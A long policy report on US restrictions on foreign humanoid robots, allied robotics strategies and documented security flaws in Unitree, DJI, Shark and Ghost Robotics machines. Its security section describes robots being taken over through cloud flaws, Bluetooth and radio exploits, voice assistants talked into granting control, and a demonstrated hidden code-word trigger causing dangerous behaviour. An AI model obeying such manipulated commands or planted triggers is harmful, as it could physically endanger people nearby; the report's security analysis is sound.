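Taxing parts would hurt American robot makers as well. The Ohio company buys $18,000 of foreign components for each robot, so a hypothetical 25% tariff would add $4,500 to the cost of each one. The tariff would also make the Buy American domestic test harder to pass, because the rules include import duties in the cost of components. Foreign components would account for $22,500 of the new $44,500 total, and the American share would fall from 55% to 49%.

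Tariffs on machine tools would cause a similar problem. A new American supplier of gears or screws would pay more for the imported grinders it needs to set up its factory.

### What Congress is considering

The FCC ban does not cover federal purchases, and some members of Congress want to restrict those too. The proposal with the best chance of passing is the Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act, or GUARD Act, which is section 163 of the House defence bill, H.R. 8800. It would bar the Pentagon from acquiring humanoids produced by China and other foreign adversaries, but would exempt fixed industrial robots and assistive medical devices.

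The House passed the defence bill on 22 July 2026, six days before the FCC ban. Congress had not finished the bill by early December, and The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes lawmakers still weighing what to include. Section 163 is therefore not yet law, and negotiators could change or remove it.

Even if the provision passes, its immediate effect may be small. Cleary Trade Watch points out that existing rules already restrict what the Pentagon can buy, and few soldiers have any use for today's humanoids. The provision would matter more if the robots became useful for moving supplies or maintaining equipment and Chinese models were much cheaper.

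A different bill, also called the GUARD Act, deals with which foreign robots companies can sell to American customers in general. The FCC ban already does much of this, but a law would be harder to undo, because a future administration could reverse the July determination without a vote in Congress.

Like section 163, the American Security Robotics Act targets government purchases, but it would apply across federal agencies and cover other ground robots as well as humanoids. It and the market-access bill are still proposals. A vote on the Pentagon's purchases would not change what a private company can buy, so news reports about "the GUARD Act" need careful reading.

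### What support American makers receive

The FCC ban also supports American robot makers by keeping new foreign competitors out. The FCC published a collection of reactions that includes praise from Brendan Schulman, head of policy at Boston Dynamics, which stands to gain from the ban. He called the FCC "the first federal agency to promulgate an impactful policy" in support of the domestic industry, which implies that he thought no other federal agency had done much for the industry by July 2026.

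The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 identifies robotics as an important next-generation technology, and the agencies behind the ban cited the plan in their determination a year later. They would probably have cited a national robotics strategy if the government had adopted one by then. The Action Plan sets priorities for AI as a whole, whereas China has set targets specifically for humanoids since 2023.

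Tax law gives more tangible help. Legislation that Trump signed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a profitable company that bought a $100,000 robot could cut that year's tax bill by $21,000. Most of the benefit comes from getting the deduction sooner, since the company would eventually have received it. The deduction is the same for foreign and American robots.

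The law favours domestic production more directly by letting companies immediately deduct the cost of research carried out in the United States and of many new factory buildings whose construction begins before 2029. These deductions are worth most to companies with taxable profits, so a humanoid start-up that is losing money may have to wait years to benefit.

Direct federal funding has been more visible further up the supply chain. The Defense Department's investment in MP Materials, for example, should give robot makers an American source of magnets. The approval process for foreign robots could also attract private investment, because applicants have to promise factories in the United States. That would increase domestic production but might not help American-owned companies.

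In 2025, the industry's North American trade body, the Association for Advancing Automation, called for a broader programme that would include a national strategy, a federal robotics office, tax incentives for companies that buy robots, and more money for training and research. Fenkell, testifying for Scale AI, added training data to these requests.

Weak demand may be the larger problem for American makers. Winning customers from Chinese rivals would not bring them as many orders as Chinese firms get from the public sector. IDC's figures imply that customers outside China bought only about 5,500 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and only some of those went to the United States. Until more American employers find a use for the robots, a protected home market will support only small production runs.

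## What are South Korea, Japan, Europe and India doing?

South Korea has the clearest plan of the four to build complete humanoids. Japan and Europe are stronger in components than in finished robots, and India has little presence in either. The US rule that bars new Chinese humanoids also bars new humanoids from all four.

### South Korea's plan to build whole robots

In April 2025, South Korea's industry ministry launched the K-Humanoid Alliance, a group of about 40 companies, universities and research institutes. Its work includes robot AI, hardware, components and engineer training, and the government wanted the country to lead the world in humanoids by 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *Official Launch of K-Humanoid Alliance*. Asia Business Outlook reports that twelve robot companies signed the founding memorandum, including Doosan Robotics, Samsung's Rainbow Robotics and HD Hyundai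 Robotics, which is separate from the carmaker Hyundai.

Reports differ on the alliance's funding. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the alliance was expected to attract more than 1 trillion won in investment by 2030, while Asia Business Daily's *'K-Humanoid' Targets Niche Markets with Specialized Technology* describes 1 trillion won as the ministry's own pledge. The expected investment would depend largely on what companies decide to spend.

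South Korea's government made a firmer commitment on 27 August 2026. It plans to spend 2.3 trillion won (about $1.5 billion) on humanoids by 2030 and to raise the home-made share of core robot parts from 45% to 80% (김, *로봇 '머리부터 관절까지' 국산화…2030년 휴머노이드 양산*, 2026). The budget minister promised 600 billion won of this for 2027 (이데일리, *박홍근 “피지컬 AI·휴머노이드 생태계에 6.7조 투입…골든타임 잡겠다*, 2026). Chinese embodied-AI companies raised from investors about nine times the entire Korean humanoid budget in the first half of 2026.

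Totals reported in news headlines for the August package range from 4.3 trillion to 6.7 trillion won, probably because they add different programmes to the humanoid money. One of these programmes provides 2.8 trillion won for trials of physical AI, another name for embodied AI, in eight industries (이, 2026, *정부, 4년간 휴머노이드에 2.3조·피지컬AI에 2.8조 투자*). Total spending on physical AI is due to rise from 900 billion won to 3.1 trillion won in 2027 (김, 2026, *정부, 내년 피지컬 AI 확 키운다…9천억→3조 1000억*). About a fifth of the 2027 amount would go to humanoids.

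Public bodies will also buy 1,080 Korean-made humanoids, according to *휴머노이드·피지컬AI에 4.3조 투입…혁신기업엔 최대 100억 지원* (곽, 2026). South Korea has about 1% of the world market, which would have been roughly 220 robots in the first half of 2026. At that pace, its makers would need almost two and a half years to fill the public order alone.

The country's targets are much larger.

| Target | Announced | Deadline |
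|---|---|---|
| Lead the world in humanoids | April 2025 | 2030 |
| Mass-produce humanoids | September 2025 | 2029 |
| Rank in the world's top three for AI robots | June 2026 | 2030 |
| Raise world humanoid market share from about 1% to 20% | June 2026 | – |
| Mass-produce humanoids | August 2026 | 2030 |

South Korea's deadline for mass production is now a year later than The Korea Times (2025) reported, and the country now aims to rank in the world's top three rather than lead. 류 (2026), in *[대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트]새만금·대경권 양대 축으로 AI로봇 글로벌 3강으로 키운다*, describes plans for production bases in Saemangeum, on the west coast, and in the Daegu-Gyeongbuk region.

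South Korea is aiming for 20% of the humanoid market (손, 2026, *김정관 “AI로봇 기업 30곳 육성…휴머노이드 시장 점유율 20% 목표*), but that looks out of reach by 2030. IDC forecasts global shipments of just over 750,000 humanoids that year, so South Korea would need to sell about 150,000. Hyundai, the country's largest robot investor, is planning for 30,000 a year.

In May 2026, South Korea's science ministry began a five-year research project with LG and the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST) to develop a humanoid with its own AI and solid-state batteries, according to Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Joins the Humanoid Race*. Solid-state batteries replace the liquid inside an ordinary cell with a solid. They could store more energy for the same weight, which would help extend robots' short working hours.

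### Hyundai's bet on Atlas

Hyundai Motor Group agreed in 2020 to buy 80% of Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the Atlas humanoid, from Japan's SoftBank. In July 2026, SoftBank exercised its right to sell its remaining 9.65% to the group (Nam, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*). The sale would leave Hyundai companies and the group's chairman, Chung Euisun, as the only owners. Chung planned to spend 120 billion won to raise his stake from 22.5% to 25% (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect*).

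Both transactions value Boston Dynamics at around 5 trillion won. Securities firms have suggested valuations as high as 100 trillion won, which would make SoftBank's stake worth 9.65 trillion won instead of the estimated 500 billion it will receive. SoftBank could have let the option expire and kept its shares. Its decision to sell is good evidence that it did not believe the highest estimates, though it may also have wanted the cash before a stock market listing that could be years away.

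Hyundai plans to put more than 25,000 Atlas robots in its own plants before it expands sales to other companies, and to be able to make 30,000 a year by 2028. The Investor reports an industry estimate that each Atlas will cost $130,000 to $140,000 to make at first, falling to about $30,000 once total production passes 50,000. Hyundai's own plants would use only about half that number, so to reach the lower cost it will have to find outside customers while the robot is still expensive, or buy many more for itself.

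The timetable is slower than the production target suggests. Atlas is due to start sorting parts for the assembly line at Hyundai's Metaplant in Georgia in 2028. Kia's Georgia plant will follow in the second half of 2029, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants*. Hyundai does not expect the robots to assemble parts until 2030. For now, they are being trained and tested. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes training at the Georgia plant in October, and The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reports that Atlas was going to a semiconductor factory for real-world testing in November.

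Hyundai Mobis, Hyundai's parts company, will open a factory in the United States in 2028 that can make 350,000 actuators a year. That is fewer than 12 per robot for 30,000 robots a year. Industry officials say an Atlas needs "more than 10", but Tesla's Optimus has 28 in its body alone. If Atlas needs a similar number, the factory could supply only about 12,500 robots a year, and Hyundai would have to buy actuators elsewhere to build 30,000.

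The American factory would still help Atlas pass the US domestic content test. Actuators make up about 60% of the robot's material costs, and the test requires American components to exceed 65%. If Mobis supplied all the actuators and Hyundai assembled Atlas in the United States, other American parts would have to make up slightly more than 5% of the cost, or just over 15% from 2029, when the threshold rises.

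This strategy does less to help South Korea reach its target of making 80% of parts at home. The country's best-known humanoid comes from an American subsidiary, will get actuators from an American factory and will start work in Georgia. Hyundai's shareholders can profit from that arrangement even if few of the factory jobs and little of the parts-making skill go to South Korea.

### Korean suppliers look for American customers

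Korean electronics firms are in a stronger position than Korean humanoid makers. LG Innotek is the only supplier of vision modules for Figure AI's Figure 03, and is developing a vision system for Atlas with Boston Dynamics. It invested $8.5 million in Figure in 2024 (Nam, 2026, *US scrutiny of foreign robots, parts likely to benefit Korean makers*). Samsung Electro-Mechanics planned to begin mass production of humanoid camera modules by the end of 2026. A single humanoid needs at least five of these modules and more than 10,000 tiny ceramic capacitors, which the company also makes.

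Analysts quoted in Nam's article expect the US ban to send more of this business to South Korea as robot makers avoid Chinese cameras. An industry official in the same article says the move away from Chinese suppliers began before the ban. The camera market is also crowded, so a customer that leaves a Chinese supplier can choose from several others.

### Japan sells to the companies it competes with

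Japan was an early leader in humanoids, and Honda's ASIMO, introduced in 2000, was for years the best-known humanoid robot. No Japanese company is among the leading makers in the 2025 and 2026 shipment counts, but Japanese firms supply many of the parts that are hardest to replace, including gears from Harmonic Drive Systems and precision screws from THK and NSK.

China makes most of the world's humanoids, so it is the largest potential market for Japanese gears and screws. Japanese suppliers could lose some of their customers if other countries ban Chinese robots. Japan's government therefore has less reason than South Korea's to want Chinese robot makers to fail, at least while they buy Japanese parts.

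Japanese suppliers' lead in precision parts may not last. In ordinary industrial robots, Chinese companies supplied over 57% of their home market in 2024, overtaking foreign firms for the first time, according to MERICS. Japan's FANUC and the Swiss-Swedish group ABB still dominate the high end. Chinese parts suppliers could similarly win orders for cheaper robots first, while Japanese suppliers keep the most demanding customers.

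Japan's national policy is broader than South Korea's humanoid plan. In December 2025 the cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan, which treats physical AI as a field where Japan can use its strength in manufacturing. The broader approach suits Japan because it has many robot and parts companies but few humanoids to subsidise.

Some Japanese companies are moving into parts that nobody yet makes in volume. In July 2026, TDK formed a partnership with LG Innotek to develop vision and tactile sensors for robots. Analysts think tactile sensors are one of the few humanoid parts that industry can't yet mass-produce, so an early supplier could become as hard to replace as Harmonic Drive is in gears. SoftBank, by contrast, agreed in October 2025 to buy ABB's robotics business, which mainly makes industrial robots, and later decided to sell its last shares in Boston Dynamics.

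### Europe and the electric-car warning

MERICS considers Europe "still very much in the game". Europe has important parts makers, including Germany's Schaeffler and SCHUNK and Sweden's SKF, and a few humanoid companies, the best known of which is Germany's Neura Robotics. It also has new companies working on AI for the physical world, such as AMI Labs in Paris, founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

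MERICS also warns that European firms could repeat their experience with electric cars, where one leading Western company, Tesla, faced many state-backed Chinese makers. It thinks China's strength in hardware could eventually let it dominate the robot market, even though its software is behind. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has also said that robotics is where electric cars were ten years ago, "a trillion-yuan battlefield waiting to be claimed".

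Europe sells very few humanoids, so it has less to lose in that market than it had in cars. Its larger businesses in industrial robots and precision parts are more exposed to Chinese competition. Chinese firms' growing share of China's industrial robot market is better evidence of that danger than the analogy with cars, although it doesn't prove that they can win in Germany or Italy.

European suppliers can't easily protect themselves by refusing to sell to China. If Schaeffler stopped supplying screws, Chinese robot makers could turn to THK or NSK and would have more reason to support a domestic supplier. If it keeps selling, it earns money from the industry's largest manufacturers but helps them compete with European robots. Bosch's investment arm has gone further by setting up a joint venture with Galbot. MERICS advises European companies to watch for Chinese firms that are trying to replace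 Western and Japanese components, but spotting these rivals early will help only if the European companies can improve their products faster.

The EU's Apply AI Strategy, published in October 2025, includes robotics among about ten sectors where the European Commission wants companies to adopt AI faster. It aims to mobilise about €1 billion across all of them, less than South Korea plans to spend on humanoids alone. National governments and private investors add to that sum, but Europe spreads its public effort over many more technologies.

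Europe has also been more open to Chinese robots than the United States. Unitree held a European launch on 22 July 2026, six days before the American ban, according to Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list*. Unitree's online shop was already offering the G1 to customers in Germany in March, and AgiBot had made its American debut in January, so the article's claim that the July launch was the first time a Chinese-made humanoid reached Western commercial markets seems doubtful.

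The US ban gives Chinese makers a stronger reason to focus on Europe. This is especially true of Unitree, which relies heavily on foreign sales. Cheap Chinese robots would help European laboratories and factories experiment, but would make it harder for Neura to find its first customers. The Commission's closest step to a restriction is its January 2026 proposal to revise the Cybersecurity Act, which would allow limits on high-risk suppliers in critical sectors. The proposal is not specific to humanoids and is narrower than a US-style ban on every foreign model.

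### India has ambitions but little production

India's electronics ministry published a draft national robotics strategy in 2023 that aimed to make the country a world leader by 2030. The draft covered robots of all kinds, including those for farms, hospitals and factories. No Indian company is among the leading humanoid makers in the shipment counts, or among the main suppliers of the gears, screws and sensors that are hardest to replace. India could assemble robots or simpler parts for companies that want to rely less on China, but that would not relieve the shortages of precision parts.

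### What the US rule does to their choices

The four have different aims and therefore different reasons to worry about the American rule.

| | Main aim | Strongest position | Relationship with Chinese robot makers | Most practical way into the US market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Whole robots and home-made parts | Electronics, batteries and Hyundai's ownership of Boston Dynamics | Mostly a competitor | Build robots and actuators in the United States |
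| Japan | Parts that are hard to replace | Gears, screws and bearings | Supplier and competitor | Supply American actuator factories |
| Europe | Parts, with a few whole robots | Screws, bearings and grippers | Supplier, partner and competitor | Supply parts or seek approval for a finished robot |
| India | General robotics capability | None yet in humanoids | Potential customer | None yet |

An allied company that wants to sell a new humanoid in the United States can build it there, mostly from American components, or ask the Department of War for a Conditional Approval. Using parts from allied countries helps much more with the second option than with the first.

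On the first route, a robot with $40,000 of components can contain just under $14,000 of foreign ones, whether they come from allies or from China. If a set of screws cost $3,000 from Japan and $1,500 from China, the Japanese set would use about a fifth of the allowance and the Chinese set about a tenth. If both were good enough, the rule would give the manufacturer an extra reason to buy the Chinese screws, which is presumably the opposite of what Washington wants.

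Under Conditional Approval, by contrast, heavy reliance on Chinese parts would probably lead to rejection, so a Korean camera or Japanese gear could help a robot win approval. The analysts who expect Korean suppliers to benefit are therefore most likely to be right about companies that seek Conditional Approval or expect the rules on Chinese parts to become stricter.

A robot that met South Korea's target of 80% Korean core parts by value could have at most 20% American core parts, so it would almost certainly fail the US test. To meet both countries' goals, a Korean company would have to make a different version for each market, which would raise costs in an industry that still sells very few robots. Hyundai can avoid much of this problem because it can afford to build an American supply chain, but a start-up in the K-Humanoid Alliance probably can't.

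Japanese and European parts makers can enter the US market more easily. Because the US test does not cover the parts inside an actuator, a Japanese gear maker can keep its most difficult work at home and sell to an actuator factory in Ohio. The rule therefore puts more pressure on allies to move robot and actuator assembly to the United States than to move precision parts production.

Japan, South Korea and the EU can use the Section 232 talks to seek lower duties on parts and machine tools than China would pay. A deal would make their components cheaper for American robot makers, but would not by itself exempt their finished humanoids from the Covered List.

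## Can an imported robot spy or be controlled from abroad?

Security researchers have taken control of several imported robots, some of them over the internet, and have recorded a Unitree humanoid sending data to remote servers. Their published findings contain no evidence that a government has used this kind of access.

US agencies relied partly on past hacking cases when they put foreign robots on the Covered List. Arguments about those cases often combine four claims that each need separate evidence: that a robot has a security flaw, that it sends data abroad, that its maker can take control of it, and that a government has used any of these. For example, a flaw may be accidental, and a data link may carry nothing more sensitive than battery readings.

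### How an outsider could reach a robot

Most connected robots keep a link to their maker's cloud servers so owners can check or steer them from a phone. If the servers don't verify who owns which robot, a stranger can do the same, possibly to thousands of robots at once.

Software updates can make lasting changes to everything a robot does. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, reports that Unitree's updates are weakly protected because an attacker can obtain the keys. None of the cases below involved a malicious update.

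Some makers also install a remote-assistance service that lets a technician log in to a customer's robot. Anyone who gets hold of the access key can do everything the technician can.

Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and handheld radio controllers work only at short range, so an attacker abroad would need an accomplice on site or a hacked device near the robot to use them.

The newest way to attack a robot is through its AI model. People can sometimes talk a robot's voice assistant into doing things its designers meant to prevent. Someone with access to the model before it reaches the customer could also hide a trigger in it. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes computer scientists who made a secret code word set off dangerous behaviour. They were demonstrating the risk and had not found the trigger in a product on sale.

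| Route | Where the attacker could be | What it could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's cloud | Anywhere | Watching through or steering many robots at once |
| Software updates | Anywhere | Lasting changes to a robot's behaviour |
| Remote assistance | Anywhere, with the key | Full control, and a way into the owner's network |
| Nearby radio | Usually the same room or building | Full control of one robot, perhaps spreading to others |
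| AI model | In earshot, or in the supply chain | Harmful actions on cue, sometimes full control |

### The hidden service in a robot dog

The Unitree Go1, a robot dog that sold in the United States for less than $4,000, came with an undocumented remote-access service. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, two security researchers who owned Go1s, published the discovery in March 2025. The service started whenever the robot was switched on, according to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!). It gave Unitree, or anyone else with a valid key, complete control of the robot and a way into the network it was connected to.

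The researchers confirmed this on each other's robots. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that outsiders could also see where the robots were and watch live video from any that were online. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been exposed. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that 1,919 devices had connected to the service, but only two were still active when the researchers looked.

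Makris and Finisterre told Unitree of their suspicions on Twitter in December 2023. When they published proof 15 months later, the company cancelled the key within two days. It later said it had shut the service down. The software stays on each Go1 until its owner removes it, so Unitree could in principle reopen the connection with a new key.

This was a backdoor in the sense of an undisclosed means of access, but that alone doesn't show that Unitree meant to spy on anyone. In TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company called the problem a vulnerability and blamed hackers who had illegally obtained the key. That explains how outsiders got in, but not why Unitree hadn't told its customers about the service. Makris told Axios that he couldn't rule out "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee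 in the US House of Representatives, called it an intentional breach of national security, but cited no evidence of intent in his statement.

The researchers also found an unfinished payment page for the service. Unitree may have planned to sell remote control as a feature and never launched it, though the researchers wondered whether the page was a cover story.

### Bluetooth and radio flaws in humanoids

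In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth link that owners use to connect a Unitree robot to Wi-Fi. Anyone in range could take full control of the computer inside a G1 or H1 humanoid, or a Go2 or B2 robot dog. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls UniPwn the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, as far as its journalists knew. The researchers warned that one infected robot could infect others nearby without human help, but the simple demonstration attack they published only restarts the robot.

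The researchers contacted Unitree about the flaw in May, but by July the company had stopped replying. On 29 September, nine days after they went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. *CVE-2025-35027*, a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, lists G1 and H1 software from version 1.4.4 and Go2 and B2 software from version 1.1.8 as vulnerable. It gives no upper limit for either range, so it doesn't show which update, if any, fixed the flaw. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2 at the time, and Makris told IEEE Spectrum that they had ignored his attempts to warn them.

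At a Hamburg hacker conference in December 2025, three researchers from Darknavy, a Chinese security company, showed how to take over a Unitree G1 through the unencrypted radio link to its handheld controller. Unitree responded that only the next generation of hardware could fix this, according to heise online's *39C3*. Robots already sold will therefore keep the flaw. The team also got full control of the robot's computer by speaking carefully chosen sentences to its voice assistant.

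*Skynet Starter Kit*, by Qu, Xu and Xiao, reports that a flaw in Unitree's cloud let the researchers take over any G1 connected to the internet. This is the paper's most important finding on control from abroad. It puts G1 sales at more than 50,000, which is hard to believe, since Unitree reported selling 5,215 humanoids of all types in 2025.

Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a new Bluetooth attack in August 2026 that worked on the G1 EDU, a version for research and teaching. The attack relied partly on Unitree's cloud, which would release a robot's secret key to any customer account without checking that the account owned the robot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that an intruder could then listen and watch through the robot, or switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). Laflamme got the attack to spread from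 one robot to another, but he tried this with only two robots in one room.

Unitree responded much better this time. It fixed the flaw in its cloud service in July, before Laflamme published, and paid him $5,000 for the two attacks. In late August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported no confirmed fix for the robot's own software. Unitree released a new version on 1 September that blocks the attack, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), but Laflamme hasn't checked it.

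### What the G1 sends to its maker

The best evidence on telemetry comes from Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) found that a G1 connected to two remote servers within five seconds of starting up, then sent a status report every five minutes without notifying its user. The paper describes the servers as Chinese infrastructure but identifies them only by their network addresses.

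In a ten-minute session in September 2025, the researchers read the reports before the robot encrypted them. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes, or a page or two of text, and covered the battery, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, the computer's workload and the running software services. A maker could use the data to diagnose faults. The data could also reveal when a factory was busy, but it would not show what the factory made.

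The G1 can capture sound and video, and it contains software for streaming video to the cloud. Many accounts say it also sends sound and video to China, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their limited inspection couldn't confirm that the robot was using these channels for surveillance. The abstract of the longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), includes audio and visual data among the information sent, but the report's conclusion lists only machine data, which fits the captured messages better.

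The amount of traffic is harder to explain. The shorter paper reports 1.03 megabits per second to one server and 0.39 to the other. At those rates, the robot would send more than 100 megabytes in ten minutes, compared with about 14 kilobytes for three status reports. The rates are high enough for compressed video, but they may be brief peaks or measurement errors. Someone would need to record and decode all the traffic over a longer period to find out.

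"Without user authorization, we do not collect any private or sensitive data," Unitree said in a statement quoted by PC Gamer. That could be true of the status reports if joint temperatures don't count as private. The voice assistant is more likely to leak private information. Its separate connection could carry transcripts of conversations, and the Darknavy team found that the assistant relied on a ChatGPT model to interpret commands.

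Owners can stop the transmissions by keeping the robot offline. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) does this with its G1, its robotics expert Jorge Pena Queralta says in ZHAW's *How secure are robots?* (2026). His view that the robot is also safe from UniPwn because the university doesn't use Bluetooth is less convincing. A Bluetooth radio that stays on can receive an attacker's signal even if the owner never uses it, and he says the university could disable Bluetooth only by removing the hardware or hacking the robot.

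### Household robots reached over the internet

The clearest case of control across borders involves a robot vacuum, the DJI Romo. In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his Romo with a PlayStation controller. DJI's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 Romos in 24 countries, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune. He could watch live video from strangers' homes. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) quotes a social media post that describes access to movement, microphones and cameras on more than 10,000 robots, but most reports use the lower figure.

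DJI, a Chinese company best known for drones, fixed the problem by 11 February and promised Azdoufal $30,000, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026). The flaw was in DJI's servers, so a single mistake exposed the owners of every affected vacuum. DJI itself could probably also have watched and steered the vacuums, since its servers could pass on the video and commands.

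The American brand Shark had a similar problem. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher known as tokay0 bought two Shark vacuums and used one to take control of the other. On models with a camera, he could also get live video, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. In one day he saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers on part of the network, and about 674,000 of those machines replied in a way linked to the command feature. He didn't try to control them. SharkNinja, the maker, fixed the flaw in July 2026.

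### Are American and European robots safer?

At least one American robot, Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, has flaws as serious as Unitree's. Armed forces and security teams use this rugged robot dog. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) describes a flaw that let an attacker impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control, because the robot's communications had no encryption or authentication. Researchers found three more flaws in 2026. One let anyone connected to the robot's own Wi-Fi watch through its cameras and steer it without a password, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026). Another could let an attacker lock out the operator. In early December, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that INCIBE still knew of no fix for the 2026 flaws. An attacker would need to be close to the robot or on its network, so these flaws aren't evidence of control from another country.

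Other American robots have a better reputation. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of robot dogs, finds that security varies greatly between makers and reports that Boston Dynamics' Spot is widely treated as the benchmark. A good reputation is weaker evidence than a published test. There appears to be no comparable public test of a European-made humanoid.

Unitree's robots have many known flaws partly because many people have looked for them. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports ten in the Go2's combined system of robot, phone app and cloud. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to buy. His team rated the G1's security design as the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. That rating calls for caution because his team's paper also credits the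 G1 with having no hard-coded secrets, even though one of its main findings is that Unitree built the same secret keys into every robot.

A database launched on 2 December 2026 suggests that the whole industry is slow to fix flaws. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, counted 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 of which could let an attacker in over a network with no login and no action by the user. Only about half of the 255 had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the flaws the group recorded in AI software. The share of robot flaws that have been fixed is probably higher, because some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it.

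### What the cases establish

| Robot | Has a serious flaw been found? | Does data leave the country? | Can the maker take control? | Has a state used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 | Yes | Probably, including location | Yes, until the service closed | No public evidence |
| Unitree G1 | Yes | Machine data, yes; sound and video, unproven | Very likely, through its cloud or updates | No public evidence |
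| Unitree Go2, B2 and H1 | Yes | Not established by these tests | Probably, through updates | No public evidence |
| DJI Romo | Yes | Yes, live video could | Very likely, before the fix at least | No public evidence |
| Shark vacuums | Yes | Not established | Very likely | No public evidence |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Yes | Not established | Not established | No public evidence |

Any company, American or Chinese, that can send a robot new software without the owner's approval can change what the robot does. The Go1 stands out because Unitree had a ready-made way to log in and hadn't told its customers.

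The cases also come from researchers and hobbyists, none of whom caught an intelligence service using a robot. An academic review quoted by Mayoral-Vilches found that "no major, publicly documented cyberattacks have targeted humanoids to date". The review came out shortly before UniPwn, but UniPwn was a demonstration by researchers and doesn't contradict it. Spies try not to be noticed, and few robot owners keep the records that would expose them, so the lack of known attacks doesn't prove that no state has tried. Politicians who describe Chinese robots as tools of espionage still go beyond the public evidence.

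### What China's National Intelligence Law adds

Many critics argue that Chinese law could force a robot maker to help with spying in the future, so proof of past spying is unnecessary. They usually cite Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which in English translation requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law". They must also keep secret any intelligence work they know about, and the state promises to protect those who help. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request this help.

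Under a broad reading of Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, Unitree would have to comply, and keep quiet about it, if a Chinese intelligence agency asked for a customer's data or for an update that switched on a robot's microphone. Lawyers disagree about whether the article requires this, because it doesn't mention data, products or customers abroad.

The Chinese telecoms company Huawei argued for a narrow reading of the law when it faced American restrictions in 2018. It gave the FCC an opinion in which the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that the law doesn't let the government order manufacturers to plant backdoors and doesn't bind their foreign subsidiaries. Supporters of this view point to the words "in accordance with law" and to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights and lawful interests.

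Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, criticised that opinion in 2019, arguing that legal limits offer little protection when a company can't realistically resist the government in court. Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale Law School, thinks that both sides pay too much attention to Article 7. The wording is vague, and the Chinese authorities have plenty of other ways to pressure a company. If Clarke and Daum are right, a better-worded law would do little to reassure foreign customers.

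Other governments can also demand data from companies. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can obtain data that US providers store abroad. The main difference from China is that an American company can challenge the order before an independent judge. Chinese law lets people complain about intelligence officers who abuse their powers, but it offers no comparable check before a company has to comply.

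Article 7 is therefore good reason to think the Chinese state could get whatever a Chinese maker can get. For the Romo before its fix, that could have included live video from people's homes. For the G1, the data it has been shown to send is mostly about its batteries and joints, so a spy would want the maker to change the robot's software first. The law is irrelevant to flaws like UniPwn, which any country's agents could use without Unitree's help if they got close enough to the robot.

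### Are these just ordinary connected devices?

Weak passwords, shared keys and poorly secured cloud servers have been common in cheap cameras and baby monitors for years. Schneier on Security's *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (2026) says of the Romo case, "The IoT is horribly insecure, but we already knew that." The IoT, or internet of things, means everyday devices with a network connection. Pena Queralta likewise sees robots as much like drones, phone apps and other smart devices that send data to their makers. He thinks it matters whether companies disclose this and whether customers read the terms.

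This objection is right about the causes, since the flaws in Unitree's robots are familiar. The remedies are familiar too. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, advises businesses to treat a robot as a networked computer with cameras, microphones, radios and motors. That means stricter purchasing rules and tighter control of the networks the robot joins.

*Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Prague research institute CIIRC CTU, argues that humanoids are more sensitive than surveillance cameras or conventional industrial robots because a failure can affect physical safety as well as data. The argument is only partly persuasive. Cameras are the weakest example of a feature that supposedly sets robots apart, since laptops and phones have them too. Access to workplaces is a little stronger, because a robot might work all day in a laboratory where visitors have to leave their phones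 outside, and it can carry its camera from room to room.

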